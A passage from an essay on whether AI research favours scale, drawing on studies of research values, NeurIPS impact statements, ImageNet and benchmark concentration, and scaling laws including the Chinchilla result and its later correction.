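Casper and colleagues cited the count of values in AI papers without comparing it with a count from another field. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) provide part of that comparison in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*. They collected 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, covering 32 subfields of computing and 86 journals and conferences. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values, listed words that indicate each value, and used the lists to classify the rest.

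Performance and efficiency were prominent in two old branches of computing, operating systems (the software that manages a computer's resources) and computer architecture (the design of processors). In AI subfields such as computer vision, researchers stressed performance, generalisability and novelty. Researchers in computational biology, human-computer interaction and the ethics of computing were less likely to mention efficiency or novelty than those in traditional fields. They were more likely to mention openness, which here includes sharing data and making results reproducible.

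The emphasis on performance is therefore not unique to AI. People who design processors also want them to be fast, and few readers would see that as a sign of the designers' wealth or sex. Generalisability is more distinctive of AI, but a model that works only on its training examples is useless, so the task could explain that emphasis too. So the critic's argument has to rest on how AI researchers define these values or on what they leave out.

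The comparison has an important gap, however, because researchers in operating systems and AI may have similar backgrounds, attend the same universities and work for the same companies. If most of computing shares a single culture, we would expect to find the same values in its different branches. A comparison with fields outside computing would be more useful, and Jiang and colleagues name it as a next step.

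Counting by word list is also less reliable than reading. The lists' F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged sentences that are correct with the share of relevant sentences found, ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 out of 1. Birhane and colleagues had tried automatic labelling and rejected it because it favoured values that are easy to spot and missed those expressed more subtly. This matters most for social aims, which authors can describe in many ways.

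Bhatt and colleagues looked for the same ten values in 81,178 introductions from 11 computing communities. They calculated how often each value appeared in each community and compared the resulting profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two profiles have the same proportions and 0 when they have no value in common. Natural language processing scored 0.97 against the other communities, and machine learning scored 0.88.

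A similarity of 0.88 leaves room for real differences, even though both figures look close to 1. For example, one community might mention performance in 10% of sentences, efficiency in 5% and fairness in 1%, while another mentions them in 10%, 1% and 5%. Their similarity would be 0.87, although they have opposite priorities on efficiency and fairness. So these results do not show that machine learning researchers have the same values as everyone else in computing. They also show little about social aims, because in a test only a third of the sentences that the classifier flagged as being about society really were. Scalability does not appear separately because the scheme counts it as part of efficiency.

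Bhatt and colleagues also found that numbers appeared as evidence in 0.47% of sentences in machine learning introductions, compared with 0.63% elsewhere, and that researchers in education and economics used them often. This goes against a common impression of machine learning. An interviewee described it as a community that values numerical evidence, and Birhane and colleagues had found that value in 85% of the papers they studied. Machine learning introductions also differed less from each other in how often they used numbers as evidence, which Bhatt and colleagues take as a sign of a strong norm.

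### A threefold rise in words of scale

*Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026) reports that language of "scale" was about three times as common in machine learning abstracts in 2024 as in 2015. The paper's measure has nothing to do with the size of models, so it does not provide the direct evidence that the earlier counts lack.

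Their analysis uses ten categories of sensational language, including scale, novelty, rigour and importance. The categories cover words that make work sound bigger or better, and come from a 2022 study of promotional wording in grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research. An author could therefore raise the scale score by boasting about the extent of some experiments, without using a large model. Stating a model's parameter count as a plain number would not raise the score.

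The study does show that machine learning abstracts have become more promotional. In NeurIPS abstracts, the total frequency of sensational words rose from 1.10 to 1.69 per 100 words between 2015 and 2024. Words claiming novelty became about 2.2 times as common in machine learning. The total rose more slowly in papers outside machine learning, so a general change in scientific writing doesn't fully explain the increase.

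Competition might explain the hype in machine learning papers. NeurIPS accepted fewer than 100 papers in 1987 and about 4,500 in 2024, and researchers with that many rivals have reason to exaggerate. Rangarajan and Krishnan found that the gap in hype between machine learning and other fields widened faster after 2022, when AI writing assistants became widely available. They suggest that these tools amplify hype. If they are right, some of the recent wording reflects the tendencies of language models as well as those of the researchers who used them.

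### When NeurIPS required impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS introduced a rule that every paper must include a section on its broader impact, covering both positive and negative consequences for society. The section did not count towards the page limit. The rule works almost as an experiment on whether papers reveal their authors' beliefs.

In the older sample of influential papers, 98 out of 100 did not mention possible harm. In 2020, according to Ashurst and colleagues, 90% of NeurIPS papers included an impact statement of some substance, and 80% of all the statements contained a synonym of "negative". The comparison is rough, because one sample consists of highly cited papers and the other of a whole conference, and counting synonyms is a crude way to detect a discussion of harm. Even so, the difference is too large for the samples to explain, and researchers' beliefs cannot have changed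 that much in a year. The earlier papers must have left out possible harms at least partly because of a convention about what belongs in a paper.

The rule had little force. The organisers said that they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. Reviewers could flag ethical concerns. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, a 2021 analysis of the rule, reports that the organisers sent 13 papers to ethics advisers, rejected four of them, and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

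Many authors did only what the rule required. The average statement was 169 words long. Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed about 50 researchers, the great majority of whom had spent less than two hours on theirs. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of the statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* and found that some authors had copied the organisers' suggested sentence that the work "does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". Counting such sentences would not show what their authors believed.

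The choices that the rule left to authors are more informative. The organisers let authors declare the section not applicable if their work was very theoretical, yet 75% of those whose main subject was theory wrote something anyway. Industry authors did not opt out more often than academics. Authors opted out in 7% of papers written only by industry researchers and 11% of purely academic ones, although the industry figure rests on only eight papers. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. The developers of one of the most conspicuous examples of scale therefore still built it after considering its possible harms at some length.

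Technical values remained prominent even when researchers had to write about society. Nanayakkara and colleagues found efficiency in 30% of the statements, compared with 24% for bias and 19% for privacy. Some authors didn't say why efficiency was a benefit, but others cited lower energy use, cheaper deliveries or access for researchers without powerful computers. About 6% of the statements presented the work as making technology available to more people. Authors may have chosen such reasons because they sound good, but some did connect efficiency with wider access, the opposite of the effect Birhane and colleagues attribute to it.

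NeurIPS dropped the separate section after one year. Under the new rules (NeurIPS, 2021), authors completed a checklist and could discuss possible harm wherever it fitted in the paper. The discussion now counted towards a slightly longer page limit, so it took up space that authors could have used for experiments and proofs.

The organisers still require the checklist and reject papers that lack it without review. However, answering "no" or "not applicable" is not generally a reason for rejection, according to the instructions printed in *FormCoach* (2025). *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces guidance that the conference expects many papers to be foundational and not tied to particular applications. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), a study of how language models work internally, the researchers answered the question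 about social impact in one line, saying they did not believe the work had any direct effects.

The rule is itself evidence about the culture, because people in the field wrote it. The 2020 organisers argued that researchers should think about harmful uses as well as beneficial ones. Their successors weakened the requirement after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility. This disagreement is easy to miss in the papers, because authors on both sides had to follow the same instructions.

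## How datasets and benchmarks reward size

When NeurIPS required researchers to write about the social impact of their work, most did, whatever they thought of the rule. Rules for comparing models can similarly influence what researchers build. If a field ranks models by a score that ignores cost, and larger models score higher, researchers will build larger models even if none of them values size for its own sake.

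### How a ranking selects for size

A benchmark usually reduces each model's result to a single score, such as accuracy. Anyone can then rank the models, and a paper with the top score is easier to publish. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) describes good scores as a form of "scientific capital", which researchers seek and use to judge each other. Other teams copy the winning method and try to beat it.

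Suppose each doubling of compute adds one percentage point to a model's score. A team with 16 times its rival's compute then has a four-point lead, because 16 is four doublings. To win, the rival needs an idea worth more than four points. After many rounds, most winning papers will come from teams with a lot of compute, and newcomers will learn the methods in those papers.

The choice of score matters a great deal. Here are two invented models that detect plant disease from photographs:

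| | Accuracy | Cost of training | Points of accuracy per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | $1,000 | 90 |
| Model B | 92% | $20,000 | 4.6 |

Model B is more accurate, but Model A has higher accuracy per dollar. Accuracy per dollar is also a flawed measure, because a program that guessed at random between "healthy" and "diseased" would beat both models on it. The program would be right half the time and cost almost nothing.

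If each mistake costs $1 and the models cost the same to run, Model B's two extra points of accuracy save two cents per photograph, so it recovers its extra $19,000 after 950,000 photographs. Model B therefore suits a large agricultural company better, while a small cooperative with fewer photographs would save money with Model A. A ranking by accuracy alone favours Model B, the large company's choice, which is one reason some researchers want papers to report costs.

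A benchmark rewards size only if its score leaves out cost, which is a convention, and extra data or compute raises the score, which is a fact about the technology. If the rules require all teams to train on the same data, a rich team can't gain by collecting more, although it can still use more compute. Developers of large language models choose their own training data, so they can gain from more data as well as more compute.

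*Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how machine learning researchers make and use datasets, calls for work beyond "techniques idolizing scale". The phrase implies that researchers admire scale, but competition for benchmark scores could produce the same techniques even if they didn't.

### ImageNet and the turn to large datasets

The most influential benchmark in computer vision is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. According to *Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020), Fei-Fei Li started the project in 2007 as a junior professor at Princeton. At the time, researchers had to hand-design many of the components that recognised patterns in an image, and Li wanted to automate more of this work.

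Li took her categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, so that "chair" comes under "seat" and "seat" under "furniture". Her team searched the web for pictures of each noun, then paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to check that the pictures matched their labels. After two and a half years they had 14 million images in about 20,000 categories.

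Senior colleagues had advised Li against building ImageNet. Federal funders rejected her applications and wrote in some of their comments that the project's only redeeming feature was that she was a woman. Few researchers adopted the dataset when her team presented it in 2009, so the team started an annual contest in 2010 to attract users.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and his colleagues at the University of Toronto won the contest with AlexNet, a neural network, the kind of model used in deep learning. Dotan and Milli report that its error rate was 16.4%, about ten percentage points below the runner-up's. Nobody had entered a deep learning model in the first two years, when the best error rate was 25.8%. By 2014 nearly every entry used deep learning.

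This history counts against the view that AI researchers built large datasets because their culture already prized size. In 2007 the people who controlled funding and promotion did not want ImageNet. Li was convinced that size would help, but most of the field agreed only after a contest result. Hanna and colleagues conclude that AI's reliance on massive data is "contingent and accidental". The history supports them on how and when the change happened, but it doesn't show that the field would have kept to small datasets without ImageNet. Another large dataset might have had the same effect a few years later.

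### Did the contest stack the cards?

Deep learning models from a single Swiss laboratory had won four computer vision contests between May 2011 and September 2012, with much less effect than this victory. Dotan and Milli think one important difference was the size of the dataset. ImageNet's 2010 contest had about 1.46 million images in 1,000 categories, whereas its better-established rival, PASCAL VOC, had 19,737 images in 20 categories. Success on such a broad test raised hopes that deep learning would work elsewhere too.

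They illustrate the problem with two performance curves that cross as the training set grows. In an invented example, method A scores 80% after training on 1,000 images and 85% after a million, while method B scores 60% after 1,000 and 95% after a million. Whoever chooses the size of the training set therefore also decides which method wins. Deep learning behaves like method B, so with a large training set "the cards are stacked" in its favour.

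Dotan and Milli argue that this new standard for judging methods rose together with deep learning. They do not claim that the whole field already used it before 2012. The contest began two years before AlexNet won it, but the wider belief that researchers could make progress by enlarging datasets spread after that win. AlexNet's creators encouraged the belief by writing that faster processors and bigger datasets would be enough to improve their results. According to OpenAI figures that Dotan and Milli reproduce, the compute behind leading results doubled about every two years before 2012 and roughly every three and a half months afterwards.

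Better hardware could explain the change, since graphics processors had made large neural networks practical. Dotan and Milli answer that having the hardware does not settle whether progress should mean accuracy regardless of the resources used. Someone who cares about privacy could object to a standard that rewards collecting more data, and someone who cares about energy could object to one that ignores compute.

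Their argument shows that the standard was a choice, but it does less to undermine the result itself. Every team in the contest had the same training images, and rival methods had two years' head start on them. The contest also measured an ability that carried over to other image tasks. Dotan and Milli quote a 2019 paper by Kornblith, Shlens and Le, which noted that nobody had systematically tested whether better ImageNet models do better on other visual tasks. Kornblith and his colleagues then ran that test with 16 networks on 12 other image datasets and found a strong correlation. That doesn't help someone who has only 1,000 images or needs to understand how the model reaches its decisions.

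### What dataset creators praise

Studies that counted the values expressed in influential papers did not find size among the most common. Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021), in *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, found more direct evidence that size is valued when they studied papers introducing computer vision datasets. From 487 datasets, they sampled 113, described in 114 publications. They included the 13 most cited, each with more than 4,000 citations, and chose the other 100 at random while keeping the proportions of datasets about faces, bodies and other subjects.

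The researchers recorded 95 facts about each dataset, such as who labelled the images and whether the data were still available. They also picked out passages where authors presented something as important or desirable, and grouped them by theme. One researcher did most of the labelling, and each researcher checked five random datasets from the others. They did not calculate a measure of agreement such as kappa because they thought the labels depended too much on interpretation.

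Many of the authors openly praised size, saying that large datasets help models cope with new images, make evaluation more reliable, or are necessary for deep learning. A paper on ImageNet said that "larger and more challenging datasets are needed" for future algorithms. This praise supports step 1 of the cultural inference, that the field prizes the property, at least for dataset size. It does not directly concern model size, and Scheuerman and colleagues do not report what share of authors praised size.

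They summarise the field's priorities as four trade-offs:

- **Efficiency over care.** Authors wanted to collect and label images quickly and cheaply. One team boasted of spending less than $250 on crowdworkers. Of the 63 papers that used human labellers, only four said whether they had paid them.
- **Universality over context.** Authors aimed for datasets that would suit any setting, and rarely discussed where in the world the pictures in object recognition datasets came from.
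- **Impartiality over positionality.** Authors tried to remove human bias from the labels, but seldom discussed how the labellers' backgrounds might affect their judgement. Only five of the same 63 papers gave demographic information about the labellers.
- **Model work over data work.** Although these papers introduced datasets, 85% of them also presented a new algorithm, and only 15 were entirely about the data.

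Efficiency, meaning saving time and money on each image, helps to explain how datasets became so large. Cheap labelling made millions of images affordable. One team found that privacy concerns made it hard to obtain photographs of people before and after plastic surgery, so it took them from the web. Asking each person for permission would probably have produced a smaller dataset.

Much of this evidence is about what authors left out. An author who didn't mention pay may still have paid well, just as NeurIPS authors who hadn't mentioned harm could discuss it once the conference asked them to. Evidence of what authors did is stronger. Only 46 of the 69 web addresses printed in the papers still worked, which suggests that authors neglected their data after publication.

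Scheuerman and colleagues acknowledge that computer vision researchers might describe their own values differently. They regard their openness about their perspective as a strength. It helps readers judge the interpretation, but an analysis by a second team with a different outlook would be a better check. Denton and Hanna also co-wrote the ImageNet history and the study by Koch and colleagues, so the three works are not independent.

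### Whose datasets everyone uses

Koch and colleagues measured how far researchers rely on the same few datasets. They used Papers With Code, a website that recorded which datasets papers used, and analysed 26,691 papers on 133 tasks. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality. If *n* datasets have *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on up to *x*ₙ uses, with an average of *x̄*, then

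G = (sum of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| over all ordered pairs) / (2*n*²*x̄*)

Koch and colleagues measured how unevenly researchers use the datasets for each task with a Gini coefficient, multiplied by *n*/(*n* − 1) to correct for small samples, where *n* is the number of datasets. The coefficient is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median across tasks was 0.60. A task with four datasets would have this coefficient if one dataset had 70% of the uses and the others had 10% each. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, though the trend was weaker in research on language.

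*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) used data from the same website and found a similar pattern. The most popular 5% of vision datasets were used in as many papers as all the others combined. For language datasets, the same was true of the most popular 10%.

Koch and colleagues also assigned each dataset to the institution of its last-listed author, and found that datasets from just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. These institutions are mostly wealthy universities and companies such as Stanford, Princeton, Microsoft and Google.

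A few institutions therefore have great influence over what counts as progress. This may bring them prestige and tests that suit their own research, which gives some support to step 3, that a particular group's interests favour the property. But concentrating on a few datasets is different from preferring large ones. MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, remained popular long after researchers began to find it too easy. In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) compare popular datasets to fruit flies, which became a standard subject in biology partly because they are cheap and easy to handle. Convenience alone could produce much of the concentration.

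### The case for shared tests

Benchmarks came into machine learning after the "AI winter" of the 1980s, when disappointing results led to funding cuts. According to Koch and colleagues, government funders introduced them to judge more accurately what their grants were buying. Researchers could no longer just describe a program as promising, because funders could compare its score with others. Some dataset creators also wanted more accurate evaluation. HumanEva, a paper introducing a dataset for tracking human movement, criticised evaluation in its field as mostly informal, which made methods hard to compare rigorously.

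Shared tests can also help outsiders, because a wealthy institution pays to build the dataset and everyone else can use it. *Data Engineering for Everyone* (2021) found that 78.3% of the machine learning papers it examined from Facebook, Google and Microsoft reported results on open datasets.

AlexNet is perhaps the best example of how an open contest with a numerical score let a small university team overturn the consensus. Neural networks had been out of fashion for years, and a panel of eminent computer vision researchers might well have rejected the project. Krizhevsky trained the model on two graphics cards made for video games.

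This defence has weakened as the cost of competing has risen. A free dataset is of limited use to someone who can't afford the processors to train a competitive model. Benchmarks still provide a check on empty claims, but scores can be misleading because models sometimes rely on accidental patterns in a dataset. If most photographs of cows show grass, a model can score well at identifying cows by recognising grass.

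### Consequences for the cultural inference

Competition on benchmarks gives researchers a reason to build large models whether or not they admire size. This weakens step 5, which treats a preference for large models as evidence of culture. Suppose that without benchmarks, 90% of teams that admire size would build large models, compared with 30% of other teams. Building a large model would then be good evidence that a team admires size, because teams that do would be three times as likely to build one. If the need to publish raises the 30% to 85%, teams that admire size would be only about 1.06 times as likely as others to build one. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a team admired size would then raise that estimate only to 51% on learning that it had built a large model.

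The ranking rule is also a possible rival cause at step 4, because it can produce the effects that critics attribute to wealth or outlook. Powerful institutions may still have chosen or kept the rule because it suited them, but showing this would require records of why organisers left cost out of the score. Hanna and colleagues found that the ImageNet contest had the more modest aim of getting people to use the dataset.

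The critic can use this mechanism at step 2, the test of whether there was a workable alternative. A team that wanted to win in 2014 had little choice but to use deep learning, but the organisers could have capped the compute that entrants used or published a second ranking by cost. So the critic has a stronger case against the rule than against the researchers who followed it.

The rule is itself part of the field's culture, like the conventions for writing papers. Denton and colleagues point out that researchers come to take popular datasets for granted and forget the choices behind them. We can therefore infer that AI researchers have shared a standard that rewards size, but not that they adopted it because they are wealthy or male.

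Some researchers within the field challenge the standard. In 2021, NeurIPS created a track for papers on datasets and benchmarks, and AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022) reports that the critical study by Koch and colleagues won a best paper award there.

### Two disputes in 2026

In *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues that reviewers still apply a "complexity premium", treating large models and elaborate methods as signs of depth. Laboratories with large budgets can meet that standard more easily. Diaz-Rodriguez wants researchers to start with an idea about how models work, predict a visible pattern from it, and design the smallest experiment that could reveal the pattern.

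In a hypothetical example from the paper, a researcher suspects that language models stick more closely to a topic as the prompt gets longer, and tests this on older, freely available models with prompts of up to 200 tokens. Diaz-Rodriguez imagines a reviewer asking why the researcher didn't use longer prompts and the latest models. If the pattern is already clear at 200 tokens, a larger experiment would cost much more and explain nothing further.

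If real reviewers behave like this, they favour scale even when the research question does not need it. That would be better evidence of a cultural preference than a contest that larger models win on merit. But Diaz-Rodriguez invented both the study and the reviewer. It would be more convincing to count how often real reviewers ask for larger experiments and check whether those requests suit the question. Diaz-Rodriguez also acknowledges the worry that researchers can unconsciously tune a small experiment to confirm a favourite idea, whereas a shared benchmark is harder to manipulate. The proposed solution is to include controls that should show no effect if the idea is right.

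The other dispute is about mathematics. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours, published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* reports that it came a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems. The Chinese news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai) summarises the argument in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). The medallists accept that AI can now solve important problems, but object to companies using those problems as benchmarks. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of understanding, because it usually took a new idea, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and taught. A company that aims only for the solution may announce it before anyone has worked out what is new in it.

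Accuracy on ImageNet has a similar weakness, since a score is most useful as a sign of something else and can lose that use when people pursue it for its own sake. However, the declaration is about solving problems quickly, not about model size. It is useful for the cultural inference mainly as a comparison, because mathematicians and AI companies are judging the same results by different standards. Sang-il Oum, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, called the difference cultural. He told 정 (Jeong, 2026), in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, that mathematicians traditionally don't rush and keep developing their ideas even after writing a paper.

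Mathematicians also have interests, though, including credit for solutions and jobs for their students, and they don't all agree. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within about a week, but Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields Medal winner, published his reasons for not signing. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks what counts as understanding has always changed. Some accepted proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb, and he expects mathematicians to learn to interpret AI's results in the same way. Nguyen shares the medallists' training but works for an AI developer, so his disagreement could reflect his employer's interests or simply a different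 view of mathematics.

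## The engineering case for scale

A ranking that ignores cost favors larger models only if they score higher. Engineers have measured how much higher they score, and the results support the main alternative to a cultural explanation. According to this alternative, anyone with the money and a wish for better models would buy more compute, whatever their background or feelings about large machines. A company can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it wants to know beforehand what its money will buy. Engineers can train a series of small models and extrapolate from the results to estimate how good a model with a hundred times the compute will be, whereas nobody can reliably forecast whether a new idea will work.

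### What a scaling law predicts

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual measure of success, the loss, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After "I really like", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, averaged over a whole text. A lower loss is better, and a perfect model would have a loss of 0. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

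Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power law in parameters, data and compute, meaning that each doubling of one of these reduces loss by the same percentage. Some of these trends held over a ten-million-fold range. Design details such as a network's depth or width made little difference across a wide range, which gave engineers a good reason to spend money on size before refining the design. Kaplan and colleagues also advised training very large models on fairly modest amounts of data and stopping well before the models had finished improving.

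Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked that advice by training more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters. They used three methods to find the best balance between size and data. One of them was to fit this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the predicted loss.
- N is the number of parameters.
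- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A and a determine how much loss a limited size adds, and how quickly that loss shrinks as the model grows.
- B and b do the same for a limited amount of data.

Their published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

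The formula suggested that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this on Gopher, a model from their own company, DeepMind. They trained a new model, Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, more than four times its data and the same compute budget. Putting both models into the formula gives these predictions:

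| | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted total, including E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla's smaller size hurts its performance slightly, but the extra data helps more. With these constants, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's data would still have a loss of 1.94.

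The comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla is nearly fair in terms of compute. Using the common approximation of 6 × parameters × training tokens, Gopher took about 5.0 × 10²³ operations to train and Chinchilla about 5.9 × 10²³. Reducing Chinchilla's data to 1.2 trillion tokens would make the two equal, and its predicted loss would still round to 1.94.

A difference of only 0.05 had a large effect on benchmark scores. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from another benchmark, BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1%, compared with Gopher's 54.4%. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla is more likely to have seen some of the test material because it was trained on four times as much text, though they consider this less of a concern for these two benchmarks. They also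 used a slightly better training algorithm for Chinchilla and had only this one pair of large models to compare.

The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a chart, then refitted the formula. They noticed that error margins as narrow as the original ones would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original researchers confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the constants had made the errors worse. The new constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. Unrounded, these give losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla.

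Under the corrected formula, Chinchilla still beats Gopher, but by about half as much, and an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's data would slightly beat Chinchilla. The original formula implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20 and the other two methods supported 20. The corrected formula also gives about 20, so the practical advice held up when people set out to find errors in the formula.

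Under the same formula with the new constants, halving the loss from limited size takes about seven times as many parameters, and halving the loss from limited data takes nearly seven times as many tokens. Doing both takes about 50 times the compute. Defenders of scale can point out that the improvement is predictable, and critics that each further step takes far more compute than the last.

### What the case says about motives

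Developers' response to Chinchilla suggests that they did not want large models for their own sake. Chinchilla showed that a model with 70 billion parameters could beat one with 280 billion, and developers took its advice to train smaller models on more data, at about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but takes no account of what happens after training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how some developers now go further and deliberately train small models on far more tokens per parameter, which wastes compute during training but produces a model that is cheap to run.

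The earlier preference for oversized models could have been an honest mistake. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to use 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues advise increasing each by about 3.2 times. They trace the difference partly to the schedule engineers use to make smaller adjustments to a model as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, which made shorter runs look less effective than they could have been. Most of their models were also very small, so they had to extrapolate a long way.

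The mistake doesn't explain everything. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia then built Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens. Scaling up from GPT-3 according to the 2020 advice would have given a model of that size about 440 billion tokens, so its developers favoured size even more than the advice recommended. They may have been short of good text, or GPT-3 may already have had more data than it needed, but a taste for record parameter counts would also explain the choice. Hoffmann and colleagues complained of a "race to train larger and larger models".

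Parameter counts have also risen again since then. DeepSeek's latest large model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 3% of them on any given token. It was trained on about 21 tokens per parameter, or about 670 per parameter in use. Its developers kept the large total while avoiding most of the computation, which looks like an engineering choice. Moonshot's description of its model as "3T-class" looks more like display.

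The Chinchilla episode is good evidence that developers will give up one form of size, in this case parameter count, when it proves wasteful. It is much weaker evidence about their attachment to compute. Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training data, not whether to use that much compute. Total training compute kept growing, and a developer who loved enormous computing projects could have adopted the Chinchilla rule without making them smaller.

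### The Bitter Lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton made a broader case for scale in his widely read essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods which can use more computation eventually outperform other methods by a large margin, mainly because the cost of computation keeps falling. He thought researchers overlook this because they plan as if the amount of computation available were fixed.

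The value of building expert knowledge into a program depends on the time span. If the cost of compute halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 2.8 times as much after three years, and a researcher who has built in expert knowledge may still be ahead. After 20 years the same budget buys about 1,000 times as much, and the hand-built knowledge may have become an obstacle. In computer vision, for example, early researchers designed programs to look for edges or simple solid shapes. Modern neural networks have only a few built-in assumptions and do much better.

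*The Bitter Lesson* also gives one reason researchers keep making this mistake, which is that building in knowledge is "personally satisfying to the researcher". This is a cultural inference, because it draws a conclusion about what researchers enjoy from their technical preference. Critics who explain large models by developers' love of size apply the same form of argument to the opposite preference.

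Sutton's version has similar weaknesses. The approach he favours eventually won, but often only once computers were fast enough, and he accepts that building in knowledge always helps in the short term. A researcher with a three-year grant and a small computer could therefore have preferred hand-built knowledge without finding it especially satisfying. The essay relies on historical examples and has no interviews or surveys about what researchers felt. Knowledge engineers did tell Forsythe during her fieldwork that they thought of expertise as a set of rules, which helps fill the gap a little, though it shows what they believed more than what they enjoyed.

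The essay also complicates the critics' history, because in 2019 Sutton still thought the field had not properly learned to value computation. Fei-Fei Li's difficulty getting support for ImageNet is consistent with his view. If AI research now has a culture of scale, that culture is fairly recent. The field was already mostly male when it preferred hand-built knowledge, so its gender makeup alone cannot explain the shift to scale.

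### Problems that do not need large models

*Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) disputes the assumptions that scale is what drives better performance and that every interesting problem needs a large model. It accepts that scale is sometimes useful but argues that the field values it too much.

By one estimate, the parameter count of large models was doubling every five months, while the price of a gigabyte of memory had barely changed in ten years. Training a leading model took about a day on a games console in 2013. By 2020 it took more computation than the world's largest supercomputer could do in a day. Developers got most of the extra compute by spending more, and the rest from the falling prices that Sutton's explanation relies on. This leaves his claim about which methods win largely intact, but it matters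 for the cultural argument because somebody has to justify spending a hundred times as much on chips, whereas any developer can benefit from cheaper ones.

Their evidence on performance comes from six sets of benchmark results, in areas such as medical imaging, object detection and language. In many of them, scores rise with model size and then level off. A model of about one gigabyte does well at outlining organs in medical scans, and one of 0.7 gigabytes detects objects well. Scores vary as much among language models of similar size as between sizes. For tables of business data, decision-tree methods predict better than neural networks and train much faster.

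They also looked at published applications. One team predicting outcomes for epilepsy patients found no difference between deep learning and logistic regression, a statistical method far older than modern AI. Another reported good results from deep learning on hospital records, but its appendices showed that logistic regression did equally well. A robot that could serve dishes used a 2016 vision model with only 11 million parameters and depended mainly on training by a human. Industry surveys found that linear models and decision trees were the most widely used machine learning methods.

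These examples are strong evidence against the second assumption. Medical datasets are often small, and a large model can memorise them instead of finding a pattern that holds for new patients. If someone still insisted on a large model, a preference for size would be a plausible explanation. Varoquaux and colleagues report that reviewers do ask for large-scale experiments, and cite an example from 2024. This provides some of the evidence missing from Diaz-Rodriguez's argument, which relied on an imaginary reviewer, but a single example cannot show how common such requests are.

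The examples are weaker evidence against the first assumption. They show that size is one influence among several and that its benefits shrink, which is compatible with a scaling law. Most of them also involve narrow tasks. A hospital that wants to predict seizures doesn't need a program that can also write software, but someone who wants one system for both cannot use logistic regression. The engineering case is strongest for general-purpose models, so critics would gain more by asking why the field made them its main goal. Varoquaux and colleagues ask this, and recall a 2012 proposal that researchers should start from useful applications and fit the method to each one.

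### Whose loss goes down

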